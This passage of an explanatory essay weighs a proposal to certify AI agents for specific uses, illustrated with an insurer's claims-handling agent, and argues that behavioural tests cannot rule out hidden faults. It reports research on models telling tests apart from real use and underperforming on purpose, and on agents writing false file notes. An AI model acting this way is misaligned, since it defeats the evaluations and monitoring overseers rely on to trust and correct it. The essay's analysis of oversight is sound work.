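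The first of their two main reasons is that a model can be good at one task and bad at a very similar one. In a field experiment they cite, consultants who used AI did better on many tasks, but on one complex management problem they were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer. Permission should therefore cover a particular use, such as settling windscreen claims, rather than a model in general. The insurer would learn little about how a model handles windscreen claims from a developer's finding about the model's honesty in programming sessions.

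The second reason is that societies already trust experts whose minds they can't inspect. Hospitals decide whether to let a surgeon operate by looking at her training and results, without needing a theory of how she thinks. Patients can sue her, and a medical board can take away her licence.

Konrad and colleagues turn this into six requirements, and a deployment that fails any required one should not go ahead. For the insurer, they might look like this:

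| Requirement | What the insurer might do |
|---|---|
| A defined area of use | Limit the agent to car claims under $5,000 |
| Outputs that someone can check | Compare each file note with the logs and the garage's invoice |
| Monitoring | Re-examine a random sample of files every month |
| A responsible person | Name one manager who answers for the agent |
| A way to appeal | Let any claimant ask for a human decision |
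| A way to withdraw the agent | Require a human signature again after three false notes in a month |

This advice is sensible, and the insurer can follow most of it. But the comparison with surgeons overlooks how many claims a single fault in a model can affect. One dishonest adjuster affects only her own files, while a fault in a model can affect half a million claims at once, and those of every other firm that uses it. The institutions may also be too weak to support the argument. Konrad and colleagues themselves cite a review which found that only 9% of documents for approved AI medical devices in the United States included a study planned in advance to monitor the device after its release.

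The main reply is that tests can't show that a hidden trait is absent. Konrad and colleagues concede much of this. They cite research in which Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model from 2025, distinguished tests from real use almost as well as people did, and other work showing that models can underperform on purpose. They propose using several independent kinds of evaluator and publishing the evaluators' disagreements. That helps if the evaluators have different blind spots, but if they all rely on tests that the model can recognise, they will share a blind spot however many of them there are.

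In a clinical study by Basu and colleagues, a model's internal representations revealed hazards far more reliably than the model acted on them in its answers, with a gap of 53 percentage points. Konrad and colleagues cite this as a warning that understanding a model may not improve what it does. It also gives the insurer a reason to look inside the model, because it suggests that activations can contain evidence of a problem that the text leaves out.

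The weight a scan deserves also depends on its result. In the earlier example of behavioural tests, 150 of the 950 models with clean records were faulty. Of these, 105 would fail the insurer's scan, as would 40 of the 800 sound models, so a model that behaved perfectly in tests and then failed the scan would have a 72% chance of being faulty. None of the six requirements would stop the insurer from deploying it. The insurer could add a failed scan to its reasons for withdrawing the agent, if someone with access to the weights runs the scan and reports the failure.
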